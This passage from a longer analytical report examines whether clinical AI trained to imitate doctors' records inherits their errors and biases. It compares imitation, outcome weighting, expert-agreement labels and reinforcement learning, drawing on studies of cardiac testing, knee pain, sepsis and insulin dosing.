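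Doctors may overtreat because they fear being sued or because they are paid for each service. Such payment may be one reason Japanese clinics prescribed antibiotics for colds. A prescription looks the same in the record whether the doctor wrote it to help the patient, to earn the clinic money or to end a long consultation.

Other mistakes affect some groups more than others. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) cites studies in which Black patients with bowel cancer were less likely than white patients to receive chemotherapy and radiotherapy. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites research finding that doctors recognise heart disease later in women and give them definitive treatment less often. In American data on people with or at risk of knee arthritis, patients with household incomes under $50,000 had 37 per cent lower odds of having knee surgery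 than richer patients.

An imitation model copies such gaps even when they are not due to doctors' judgement. For example, poorer patients may be unable to take time off work for an operation, or their insurance may not cover it.

### Testing for heart attacks

Researchers need evidence independent of other doctors' opinions to show that doctors misjudge. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used what happened to patients afterwards. It studied 246,265 emergency visits to an American hospital that regularly ranks among the country's ten best, so a developer looking for doctors to copy would probably want its records.

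Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined doctors' decisions about whether to test a patient for a blocked heart artery. Doctors can order a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built an outcome-trained model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage, using 16,405 items known when the patient arrived. They then took patients who were not in the model's training data and sorted them by predicted risk.

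Doctors tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit. On average, the tests cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, which many American health economists would consider acceptable. But 62 per cent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, and tests on the fifth of tested patients at lowest risk cost about $1.35 million. Doctors tested only 38 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk band.

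It is harder to show that doctors were wrong to leave the other high-risk patients untested, because the doctors had information that the model lacked. If the model's predictions were right, testing these patients would find ten times as many blockages as the doctors had found, which is implausible. When the researchers added electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that the doctors had seen, the predicted risk fell for nearly all patients who had one. A doctor's disagreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that the doctor made a mistake.

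The patients' later health is stronger evidence. Among the untested patients in the highest-risk band, 8.3 per cent died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk exceeds 2 per cent. Some of these patients may have gone untested because they were too frail for treatment, but doctors who suspect a heart attack order an ECG even for frail patients. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, the rate was still 4.3 per cent.

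The researchers also used a natural experiment. Staff on some shifts sent more patients for testing than staff on others, and which staff a patient saw depended largely on when the patient arrived. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of about a third. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference. The study also found overtesting and undertesting in less detailed data on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States.

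The doctors' mistakes were predictable. Of the increasingly complex risk models that Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted, the one that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 items, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to textbook symptoms. They were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients at the same predicted risk. A model trained to imitate them would learn the same bias, and could reassure a junior doctor about a high-risk patient whose main complaint was nausea.

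Experience seemed to help, which supports premise 1. For each additional year since residency, doctors tested 0.58 percentage points more of the highest-risk patients and slightly fewer of the lowest-risk ones. At that rate, twenty more years would raise a testing rate of 38 per cent to about 50 per cent, so practice probably reduces the errors but does not eliminate them.

Copying only the doctors who test sparingly would make undertesting worse. On the shifts with the least testing, doctors tested 0.4 per cent of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0 per cent on the shifts with the most testing. But they also tested only 5.8 per cent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3 per cent.

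The study also shows how bias can affect a model trained on outcomes. The model counted a test as positive only if the patient then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. If cardiologists were less willing to treat women than men, the model would underestimate women's risk. This could explain why doctors appeared to test women more often than their predicted risk justified, despite evidence that doctors undertreat women's heart disease.

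### What experts missed on knee X-rays

Sometimes patients can provide the independent evidence. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations, and patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Doctors might attribute the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

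A 2021 study in *Nature Medicine* tested this conclusion using X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee, then tested it on 1,295 patients held out of the training data.

Black patients' scores on a 100-point pain scale were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by only 9 per cent, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score instead reduced it by 43 per cent, to 6.1 points. The X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade left out.

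As a check on their method, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade. It explained 87 per cent of the variation in the grades, while the pain model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain. Judged by how well each model matched its training labels, the grade model was much more successful. But a close copy of the grade would have explained little more of the racial gap than the grade itself did.

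If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would double, from 11 to 22 per cent. Nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network relied on. It was not merely recognising patients' race, because its score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education.

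The result depended on who was in the training data. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for about half as much of the racial gap as networks trained on equally large but more diverse samples. The choice of what to predict also mattered. *The Warmth of Medicine* (Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a commercial algorithm for managing patients' care that was racially biased, possibly because its developers had trained it to predict health costs instead of illness. If a group has trouble getting care, its members will cost less than equally sick people in other groups, and the algorithm will treat them as healthier.

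### When the record appears to prove the doctors right

The patients whom doctors failed to test for a heart attack could still have one later, so the mistake eventually showed up in the data. Mistaken decisions to withdraw life support can stay hidden. If doctors expect a comatose patient to die and turn off the ventilator, the patient usually dies, and the record seems to confirm their prediction.

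Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often patients who were resuscitated after their hearts stopped but later died might have recovered. They studied 1,431 such patients at one American centre. Most had died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected severe brain damage, and the others had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. A small group drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each case, and each expert in the group estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

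In 64 per cent of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1 per cent or more, and in 16 per cent, all the experts on the case did. These figures are easy to overstate, because a 1 per cent chance is small and the estimates are opinions. At least one expert put the chance at 10 per cent or more in only 14 per cent of cases. But the experts often disagreed about the same patient, and the hospital's records don't show who was right.

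Evidence from patients whose treatment continued is more reassuring. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. None of those patients had shown two or more of the recognised warning signs within 14 days, so predicting a poor outcome from several signs seems justified. Single signs were less reliable. Of the 29 patients with good outcomes who were tested for certain eye reflexes in the first week, 5 had none. If doctors had withdrawn treatment because of the missing reflexes, those five would have died, and the sign would have looked perfectly accurate.

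*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, for example when a patient who would have died anyway dies sooner. A model trained on outcomes can't distinguish the two cases because they look the same in a record, which doesn't show what would have happened if treatment had continued.

An imitation model doesn't use outcomes, so it learns when doctors withdraw treatment and advises junior doctors to do the same. If a hospital later checks the model's advice to withdraw treatment, it will find that nearly every patient whose doctors followed that advice died. The hospital could mistake these deaths for evidence that the model is excellent at recognising hopeless cases.

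*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for models that predict outcomes. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, then reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

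Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive six months with radiotherapy and 25 per cent without it. By withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, the new policy causes 15 more deaths within six months for every 100 of them. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the policy has widened the difference in survival between the two groups.

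Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where everyone previously received the treatment and it harms nobody, withholding it from patients with a poor predicted outcome can never lower the model's AUROC. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would therefore see no reason to stop withholding the treatment.

The same thing could happen over successive rounds of training. If juniors follow an imitation model's advice to withhold a treatment, their decisions enter the records and the next version learns from them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that rules out heart-lung support for patients who have had stem-cell transplants because few of them survive. If heart-lung machines later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out because it would have stopped using the machines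 on them.

### Whether a model's bias is easier to find than a teacher's

Senior doctors pass on their biases when they teach, so a fair evaluation has to compare the model with them. Defenders of training on doctors' records can argue that a model at least makes the bias measurable, because a developer can change the patient's sex in a record and check whether the model's advice changes. The developer can repeat this test thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas nobody can show a consultant the same patient once as a man and once as a woman.

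In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to emulate emergency triage, in which a nurse scores how urgently each arriving patient needs care. They tested the approach on more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital. They then changed only the patient's sex in the notes and compared the scores. The group had made the same comparison with four language models in an earlier paper, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), and those models rated women as less severely ill than men with the same recorded condition.

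This is direct evidence that a model trained on clinicians' decisions can give unequal advice. The researchers wanted to expose bias in the nurses' decisions, but their method can't fully establish it, because swapping the sex in a note holds constant only what the nurse wrote down. If men tended to look sicker than women with the same note, the model would learn to rate men as more urgent even if every nurse had been fair.

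A language model may also have biases that do not come from doctors' records. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) measured how a patient's race and sex changed the words predicted by a model trained on hospital notes. About 66 per cent of the significant associations contradicted the patterns in the notes, rising to 80 per cent for Black patients. The audit covered descriptions of patients, not treatment, but it suggests that some of what such a model associates with a group comes from sources other than clinicians' notes.

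General language models, which are not trained to copy a particular hospital's staff, also differ from one another. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five of them on triage. Changing the patient's sex altered DeepSeek-V3.1's score in 12 per cent of cases, usually to the woman's disadvantage, and Nemotron-3-Super's in 44 per cent, slightly more often to the man's disadvantage. If both had only absorbed medicine's biases from their training text, their results would probably be more similar. A developer who wants to measure the bias in a hospital's own decisions would do better with a simpler model trained only on that hospital's records.

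Even a clear result from a swap test shows only that the advice differs between groups. In the painkiller example, the test would reveal the gap but not whether doctors were undertreating group B or overtreating group A. Some differences are also medically justified. For example, men and women may need different doses of the same drug. Deciding which advice is right requires a trial, later outcomes or, as with the knees, the patients' own reports.

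The argument that a model exposes bias is therefore strongest for unequal treatment between recorded groups, in decisions where the hospital can find out how patients fared. It is weaker for outdated practice and delayed treatment. Because these affect everyone, a developer can't detect them by changing the patient's recorded group and has to compare the model's advice with current guidelines. That comparison isn't possible for decisions that guidelines leave to judgement, which are the ones the proposal is meant to help with. Mistakes in withdrawing life support are even harder to detect, because the evidence can come only from patients whose treatment continued.

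A model's bias will be corrected only if someone looks for it and acts on what they find. A developer who corrects the model, by methods such as learning from outcomes, corrects the advice for every junior who uses it, while changing the habits of several hundred senior doctors could take years. Until the model is corrected, every junior who uses it gets the same biased advice, whereas a junior who trains under several consultants will at least hear them disagree.

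## Ways to learn from good decisions and discount bad ones

Treatment records contain mistakes, but a developer doesn't have to train a model to copy every decision in them equally. The developer can train it to copy only the doctors whose patients did well, give some decisions more weight than others, use experts' decisions only where they agree, or train the model on patients' outcomes. Each method relies on some sign that a decision was good, and every such sign is sometimes wrong.

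### Choosing doctors and cases by results

Raw death rates favour doctors who treat healthier patients, so researchers adjust for case mix, the differences between doctors' patients. They estimate each patient's risk of death from age, diagnosis and other illnesses, then add up the risks for each doctor's patients to get an expected number of deaths. Suppose Dr A and Dr B each treat 200 patients. Dr A has 20 deaths against an expected 26, and Dr B has 12 against an expected 11. Dr A has the higher death rate but the better adjusted result, so a developer would train the AI to copy Dr A.

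That could still be a mistake. An average doctor with Dr A's patients would see 20 or fewer deaths about one time in eight by luck. Adjustment also corrects only for recorded differences. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that experienced physicians are likely to see more severe cases than juniors. If the record understates that severity, the experienced physicians will look worse than they are, and the developer may drop doctors worth copying. The Stanford researchers who selected low-mortality clinicians for their ordering program saw no benefit from doing so.

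A developer can instead select individual cases that ended well, but this may help only a little. Suppose 90 per cent of patients recover on the better of two drugs and 80 per cent on the worse one, and doctors choose the better drug 70 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps only the patients who recovered, the better drug's share of the training data rises from 70 to about 72 per cent. Most patients on the worse drug recovered anyway, so most of the mistaken choices stay in the data. More than half of the discarded decisions were correct, even though the patients did not recover.

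Selecting cases works better when the result depends mostly on the decision. For example, a doctor can learn a lot about an insulin dose from a glucose reading a few hours after the injection, but very little about any one order from a patient's survival after a month in intensive care.

### Giving pivotal decisions more weight

A patient's stay may include dozens of decisions, only a few of which affect the outcome. The computer scientist Md Mirajul Islam addresses this problem in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation on learning from recorded human decisions. Its medical chapters concern septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

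One method in the dissertation gives each patient's whole course of treatment a single weight, based on a quality score. The model can then learn something from mediocre courses without copying them as closely as good ones. On the largest of three hospital datasets, this worked better than training on good courses alone, but on the smallest it worked worse.

A later method, called CCHAL, weights each decision separately by multiplying two numbers:

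- Credit estimates how much the decision contributed to the quality score of the whole course. The method assumes that similar treatments given to similar patients deserve similar credit, so a treatment that recurs in high-scoring courses earns more.
- Criticality measures how differently doctors acted in successful and unsuccessful cases. For each moment in an at-risk patient's stay, the method finds the 15 most similar moments among at-risk patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar among those who developed it. If doctors gave a treatment in 12 of the 15 moments in both groups, the decision counts as routine. If they gave it in 12 of one group and 3 of the other, it counts as pivotal.

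Training then maximises Σ wᵢ · log π(tᵢ | xᵢ), where wᵢ depends on a decision's credit and criticality. The same formula describes AISACS, except that wᵢ there depends on how rare the decision's direction is. The model copies decisions only from patients who avoided shock and uses the other patients for contrast.

Islam compared CCHAL with plain behaviour cloning and with the best earlier method, which divides a stay into phases but gives every decision within it equal weight. The table shows how well each method predicted clinicians' treatment decisions, measured by AUROC.

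| Records | Behaviour cloning | Best earlier method | CCHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiana Care, 3,726 patient stays | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Mayo Clinic, 5,110 stays | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, 8,188 stays | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The gain is clear at Christiana Care, small at the Mayo Clinic and absent in MIMIC-III. Islam suggests that intensive-care patients are all so ill that few decisions about their care are routine, so the method has little to discount. The scores for behaviour cloning are suspiciously low, since 0.50 is no better than guessing and imitation models usually score higher. The comparison with the earlier method is therefore more informative.

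All these figures measure agreement with clinicians, so they don't show that patients would do better. In one Christiana Care case, CCHAL recommended a first treatment 65 minutes after the patient arrived, about seven hours before the clinicians gave one. The patient already had abnormal vital signs, so the advice may have been timely, but a model that recommends treatment too readily would also recommend it early.

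The criticality score can attribute an outcome to treatment when the severity of the illness caused it. Doctors may treat one of two patients differently because that patient looks sicker in a way nobody recorded, and the patient may then develop shock because of the illness. The method would mark the decision as pivotal and learn to avoid what the doctors did. It also can't correct a mistake that all the doctors make, because they then act the same way in successful and unsuccessful cases, and the decision gets a weight near zero. The low weight may at least stop the model from closely copying routine overtreatment, as Islam suggests, but checking this would require knowing which treatments were unnecessary.

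### Trusting experts where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement between experts as the sign of a good decision. Hospitals rarely have several doctors assess the same patient independently, so the researchers have to infer agreement from records with one decision per case.

It starts with an ordinary imitation model. If the model can predict a decision with at least 95 per cent confidence, the experts probably agree about patients of that kind. However, one doctor may have treated nearly all of them, in which case the model has found only that doctor's habit. The method therefore calculates how much the prediction would change if each doctor's cases counted slightly more, and drops cases where one or a few doctors dominate. It then trains a new model on mixed labels:

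label = the expert's decision, if the experts appear to agree
label = the observed outcome, otherwise

An expert's decision can reflect needs that the outcome doesn't capture. For example, a triage model trained to predict hospital admission will miss patients who need urgent pain relief but don't need to be admitted. The method also avoids some of the trouble with unrecorded information, because if the recorded data predict a decision almost perfectly, the decision can't depend much on anything else.

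The researchers tested this using real vital signs from an emergency department and 20 simulated triage experts. They defined which patients needed priority, so they knew the right answers. The table gives each model's AUROC for identifying those patients.

| How the simulated experts behave | Outcome-trained model | Imitation model | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| They guess about some patients and are nearly always right about the rest | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
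| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method works well when only some experts are biased, or when experts share a bias but apply it inconsistently. In the last row, the bias is unanimous and the method cannot distinguish it from expertise, so it does much worse than ignoring the experts. The simulation favours the method in the other rows, because the researchers made the experts reliable about the patients whose needs the outcome label missed. In their test on real decisions about calls to a child-protection hotline, the method also improved results for high-risk cases that the outcome label missed.

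De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the mixed labels change the share of each group that the model selects. In the simulations, the gap between the shares of women and men selected changed by 10 to 21 percentage points when the method worked and by 59 points when it failed. A large change is a warning, though it could also mean that the experts had corrected a bias in the outcome. The check would miss a mistake that affects everyone, such as the routine use of lidocaine after heart attacks, and so would any test of whether doctors agree.

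Agreement among experts also helps juniors less than it might seem, because experts agree most readily about what the textbook says. The advice would be most useful where specialists agree with one another but juniors disagree with them. A developer could look for such cases by training separate models on specialists' and juniors' records.

In another version of the method, the model gives no advice on cases where experts agree. This makes sense if the user is one of those experts, but a junior doctor needs advice on those cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing the experts' predicted decision instead may suit a model that a top hospital trains for wider use.

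### Learning from outcomes instead

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the assumption that the expert was right. It requires three definitions. The state describes the patient at a given time, the action is the treatment, and the reward is a number that says how good the result was. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, and many methods find one by estimating a value Q for every action in every state:

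Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Because each value includes the value of the next state, a treatment's value can reflect a recovery that happens weeks later.

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It advises doctors on treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can progress to septic shock. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally give intravenous fluids until blood pressure stops improving, then add vasopressors, drugs that raise it further. More than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree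 about how to balance the two treatments.

Komorowski and colleagues grouped intensive-care records into 750 patient states and divided time into four-hour steps. At each step, their system chose one of 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It received a reward of 100 if the patient survived 90 days and a penalty of 100 if the patient died. The researchers estimated that its policy would earn a higher average reward than the clinicians' own, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the system recommended.

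Even a useless rule could produce the finding about mortality. Stable patients usually receive modest doses and survive, while the sickest receive extreme doses and often die, so a rule that recommended the same modest dose for everyone would also best match the doses survivors received. An editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, describes the same kind of result for a later system that advises on fluids, and says the system's usefulness remains limited without prospective tests.

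Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019 after examining its advice for individual patients. The same year, Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. They urged readers to ask whether a system has all the information that influenced the doctors, and how many patients in the data received the treatment it recommends.

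### Confounding by indication

Doctors give strong treatments to patients who seem to need them, so those patients often do worse than others even when the treatment works. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. For example, 1,000 sepsis patients could have identical records even though doctors can see at the bedside that half of them are sicker.

| Patients | Survival with an early vasopressor | Survival without one |
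|---|---|---|
| Visibly sicker | 60% of 400 | 50% of 100 |
| Less sick | 90% of 100 | 85% of 400 |
| All patients, as the record shows them | 66% of 500 | 78% of 500 |

The drug helps both groups, yet in these records it appears to reduce survival by 12 percentage points. A reinforcement learning system trained on them would learn to withhold the drug, and adding a million more patients would only increase its confidence in that mistake. An imitation model would do better here, because it would at least learn that doctors often give the drug.

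Statistical methods can correct for recorded differences in how sick patients were. *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual assumptions behind these methods. Every treatment must have some chance of being chosen in every situation, and the data must include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the result. The second assumption is hard to believe of a hospital ward, for the same reasons that make premise 2 doubtful.

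Bica and colleagues also combine outcomes with expert judgement. Their method estimates how each cancer treatment would affect tumour size and side effects, then infers from doctors' choices how much weight they give to each outcome. A doctor who gives tumour size more weight is treating more aggressively. A junior doctor could learn from seeing that trade-off, though the weights reflect doctors' preferences, not necessarily patients'.

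### Testing advice that doctors rarely followed

Even without confounding, old records are a poor test of a new treatment policy. The usual method, off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to patients who received what the new policy recommends. If doctors' choices match the policy half the time at each of ten steps, only about one patient in 1,000 receives the recommended treatment at every step. In a dataset of 17,000 patients, the estimate would depend largely on about 17 of them.

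*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive-care unit that other researchers built from MIMIC-III to compare sepsis treatment policies. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which make 17,825 combinations. Doctors had used only 2,238 of these more than 20 times, the threshold for estimating what happens next, so the simulator's outcomes for the rest are made up.

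The default assumption is that a rarely used treatment works about as well as the average of the common ones. Under this assumption, a policy that picks treatments at random would save 78.0 per cent of patients, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2 per cent. If rarely used treatments always killed the patient, the random policy would save 0.8 per cent and the clinicians' policy 41.6 per cent. If they worked much better than the common ones, the random policy could save as many as 99.7 per cent and the clinicians' policy 89.2 per cent. The data don't show where in these ranges either policy's true survival rate lies.

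Alif and colleagues then checked which comparisons between policies would hold regardless of the rare treatments' effects. Only 6.6 per cent of the comparisons involving a policy that uses rare treatments held. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than common ones raises this to 46.3 per cent, but it also rules out the most exciting result reinforcement learning could produce, a rarely used treatment that works better.

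Later work on sepsis has mostly changed the algorithms. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the core algorithm of an earlier system from MIT and Imperial College London. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) proposed new ways to define the reward and evaluate policies, because the field still faced "a severe evaluation challenge". *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluates its policy partly by agreement with clinicians, since its developers did not test it on live patients. Agreement is an awkward measure for a method meant to improve on clinicians, because it falls as the policy improves on their decisions.

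Developers can keep the advice testable by penalising departures from recorded practice, as Weisenthal's λ does. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined the two aims during training. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) balances them when a language model selects a treatment. That system writes its explanation only after choosing the treatment, so the explanation can't influence the choice, and junior doctors should not read it as the reason.

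### The 2023 insulin study

Insulin dosing suits reinforcement learning much better than sepsis treatment does, because the reward arrives within hours. Wang and colleagues used records covering 119,941 days of treatment for 12,981 inpatients. The state summarises a patient's glucose readings, laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs. The action is an insulin dose, and the reward depends on keeping glucose in range. The system trained by choosing doses for its patient model, which predicts glucose.

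The patient model's blood glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, about a third of the width of the target range. It could therefore easily predict a safe reading for a patient whose glucose was about to fall too low, which makes its additional training on clinicians' doses important.

The system chose doses closer to an expert panel's than junior doctors did, though not as close as senior doctors did. In a separate comparison of 45 patients, reviewers who did not know who or what had produced each plan preferred the system's to the treating doctors' in about 64 per cent of cases. Both results support the claim that the system could help junior doctors, though they rely on experts' opinions of the doses.

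Wang and colleagues also tried the system on 16 patients for five days. Doctors accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations, and average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L with no severe hypoglycaemia. Like the trial by Chen and colleagues, this one had no comparison group. The developers had excluded patients taking steroids from the training data, so a junior doctor treating one would be relying on the system for a kind of patient it was not trained on.

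Islam's dissertation on septic shock includes a rare live comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning, in which 104 students used tutoring software in a classroom. One version of the software imitated the study choices of successful earlier students, drawn from a pool of 244, while another used reinforcement learning on the records of 2,716 students. After adjustment for starting level, students using the imitation version scored higher on the final test, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048 on a one-sided test), and other measures showed no significant difference. This suggests that copying a few well-chosen demonstrators can compete with learning from outcomes, at least where mistakes are harmless.

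### Limits, expert review and a range of choices

Hospitals can set fixed limits on what any of these models recommends. For example, the software might refuse to recommend more insulin after a low blood sugar reading, or cap how much a dose can change in a day. In 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues defined four kinds of hazardous decision in sepsis care and retrained the AI Clinician with a reward that penalised them, which made its advice safer on past records. Such limits catch extreme errors but not subtler ones, such as leaving a failing treatment unchanged. If they are too strict, they also block the departures from guidelines that make a specialist's advice valuable.

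Expert review can catch some of the quiet errors. Specialists could check a sample of the model's advice each month, focusing on cases where it differs from guidelines or from the outcome-trained model. This works only if the reviewers don't share the error, and it takes their time.

The software could also present several treatments instead of recommending one. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) cites research on policies that offer clinicians a set of nearly equivalent treatments and let them choose. An imitation model could likewise show what specialists gave to similar patients and how those patients fared. The junior doctor would see that specialists disagree, which a single recommendation hides, but might also assume that the treatment with the best results caused those results.

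### One patient, three methods

In the earlier example, the team halved a 70-year-old patient's steroid dose this morning, and the patient left most of lunch uneaten. Yesterday's evening insulin dose was 20 units. Suppose the hospital has records of 200 similar patients on the day their steroid doses were halved, with the following results.

| Evening dose | Patients | In range next morning | High next morning | Low overnight |
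|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, unchanged | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 units | 120 | 84 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 units | 72 | 47 | 23 | 2 |

Specialists chose 16 units for 60 per cent of these patients, so a plain imitation model would recommend 16 units. Training the model only on the 135 patients with good readings would not change its recommendation, because a similar share of them, 62 per cent, received 16 units.

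Specialists reduced the dose in 96 per cent of cases, so the agreement method recommends a reduction with high confidence. They did not agree on how much to reduce it, so the method has to use outcomes to determine the amount.

The dose that reinforcement learning recommends depends on the reward. If a reading in range earns one point and any other reading earns nothing, 16 units scores 0.70 and 12 units scores 0.65, so it recommends 16. If a low reading instead loses three points, the scores become 0.40 and 0.57, so it recommends 12. A patient model might predict that 8 units would be better still, but the hospital couldn't check this because no patient in these records received 8 units.

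None of the methods accounts for the patient's uneaten lunch. If specialists gave 12 units mainly to patients who were eating poorly, those patients were already more likely to develop low blood sugar, and the table understates how well the smaller dose protected them. A junior doctor who sees only "16 units" may accept it, but one who sees the whole table and has noticed the uneaten lunch has a good reason to choose 12 or call a specialist.

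## Carrying one hospital's habits to other hospitals and poorly resourced clinics

Doctors at different hospitals often treat similar patients differently, and an imitation model learns how the doctors at its own hospital treat them. Premise 4 is that the copied skill still helps where the junior works. This depends largely on why the hospitals differ. If the junior's patients need different treatment, the model's advice will be wrong for them. If the two hospitals merely have different habits, the model's advice may be as good as or better than what the junior would learn locally.

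### Habits and justified differences

Practice variation means differences in treatment between doctors, hospitals or regions that patients' needs and wishes do not explain. John Wennberg, who studied it at Dartmouth Medical School, noticed an extreme example in two neighbouring Vermont towns. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 70 per cent of children in Stowe had their tonsils removed by the age of 15, compared with 20 per cent in Waterbury. Decades later, a researcher told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that children in Lebanon, New Hampshire, were more than twice as likely to have the operation as children in Bangor, Maine, and that social and economic differences explained only a small part of the variation.

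A developer could train one imitation model on Stowe's records and another on Waterbury's. If the records didn't show which children needed the operation, software that displayed only the most likely decision would recommend it for every child in Stowe and none in Waterbury. At least one model would give bad advice, even though both accurately copied the local doctors.

Wennberg (2002), in *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, divided medical care into three categories, which help to separate habits from justified differences.

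- Effective care has proven benefits, so nearly every eligible patient should receive it. One example is a beta blocker after a heart attack. Even among the regions that contained America's most highly rated heart hospitals, the share of suitable patients who went home with the drug ranged from under 40 per cent to 83 per cent.
- Preference-sensitive care involves a choice between acceptable options, such as removing a breast tumour or the whole breast. The patient should decide, but doctors' opinions usually prevail. Residents of New Haven were more than twice as likely as residents of Boston to have heart bypass surgery, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the arteries of the neck. The two populations were similar, and their overall rates of surgery were nearly identical.
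- Supply-sensitive care includes the appointments, tests and hospital stays of people with chronic illnesses. How much of it they get depends mainly on how many doctors and beds the area has.

Boston and New Haven both have famous teaching hospitals, so a developer could not have used reputation to decide which city's surgeons to copy. Chronically ill patients of Massachusetts General Hospital were hospitalized 1.5 times as often as similar patients of Yale-New Haven Hospital. Wennberg found no sign that people lived longer in areas with more such care. A model that copied Massachusetts General would therefore probably fill a smaller hospital's beds without helping its patients.

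One can test whether a difference in treatment between two hospitals is justified by imagining that their doctors swap places. The difference is justified if the doctors would adopt each other's treatments once they had met the new patients and seen what the pharmacy stocked, but it is a habit if they would treat patients as before. An imitation model moved to another hospital always recommends the same treatments as before, unless something in its inputs reflects the move.

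### How Watson for Oncology learned

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the main historical case of using one hospital's judgement to guide treatment around the world. The software took in a cancer patient's details and sorted possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, that the hospital's doctors would train the software. A few years later IBM began selling it in Asia.

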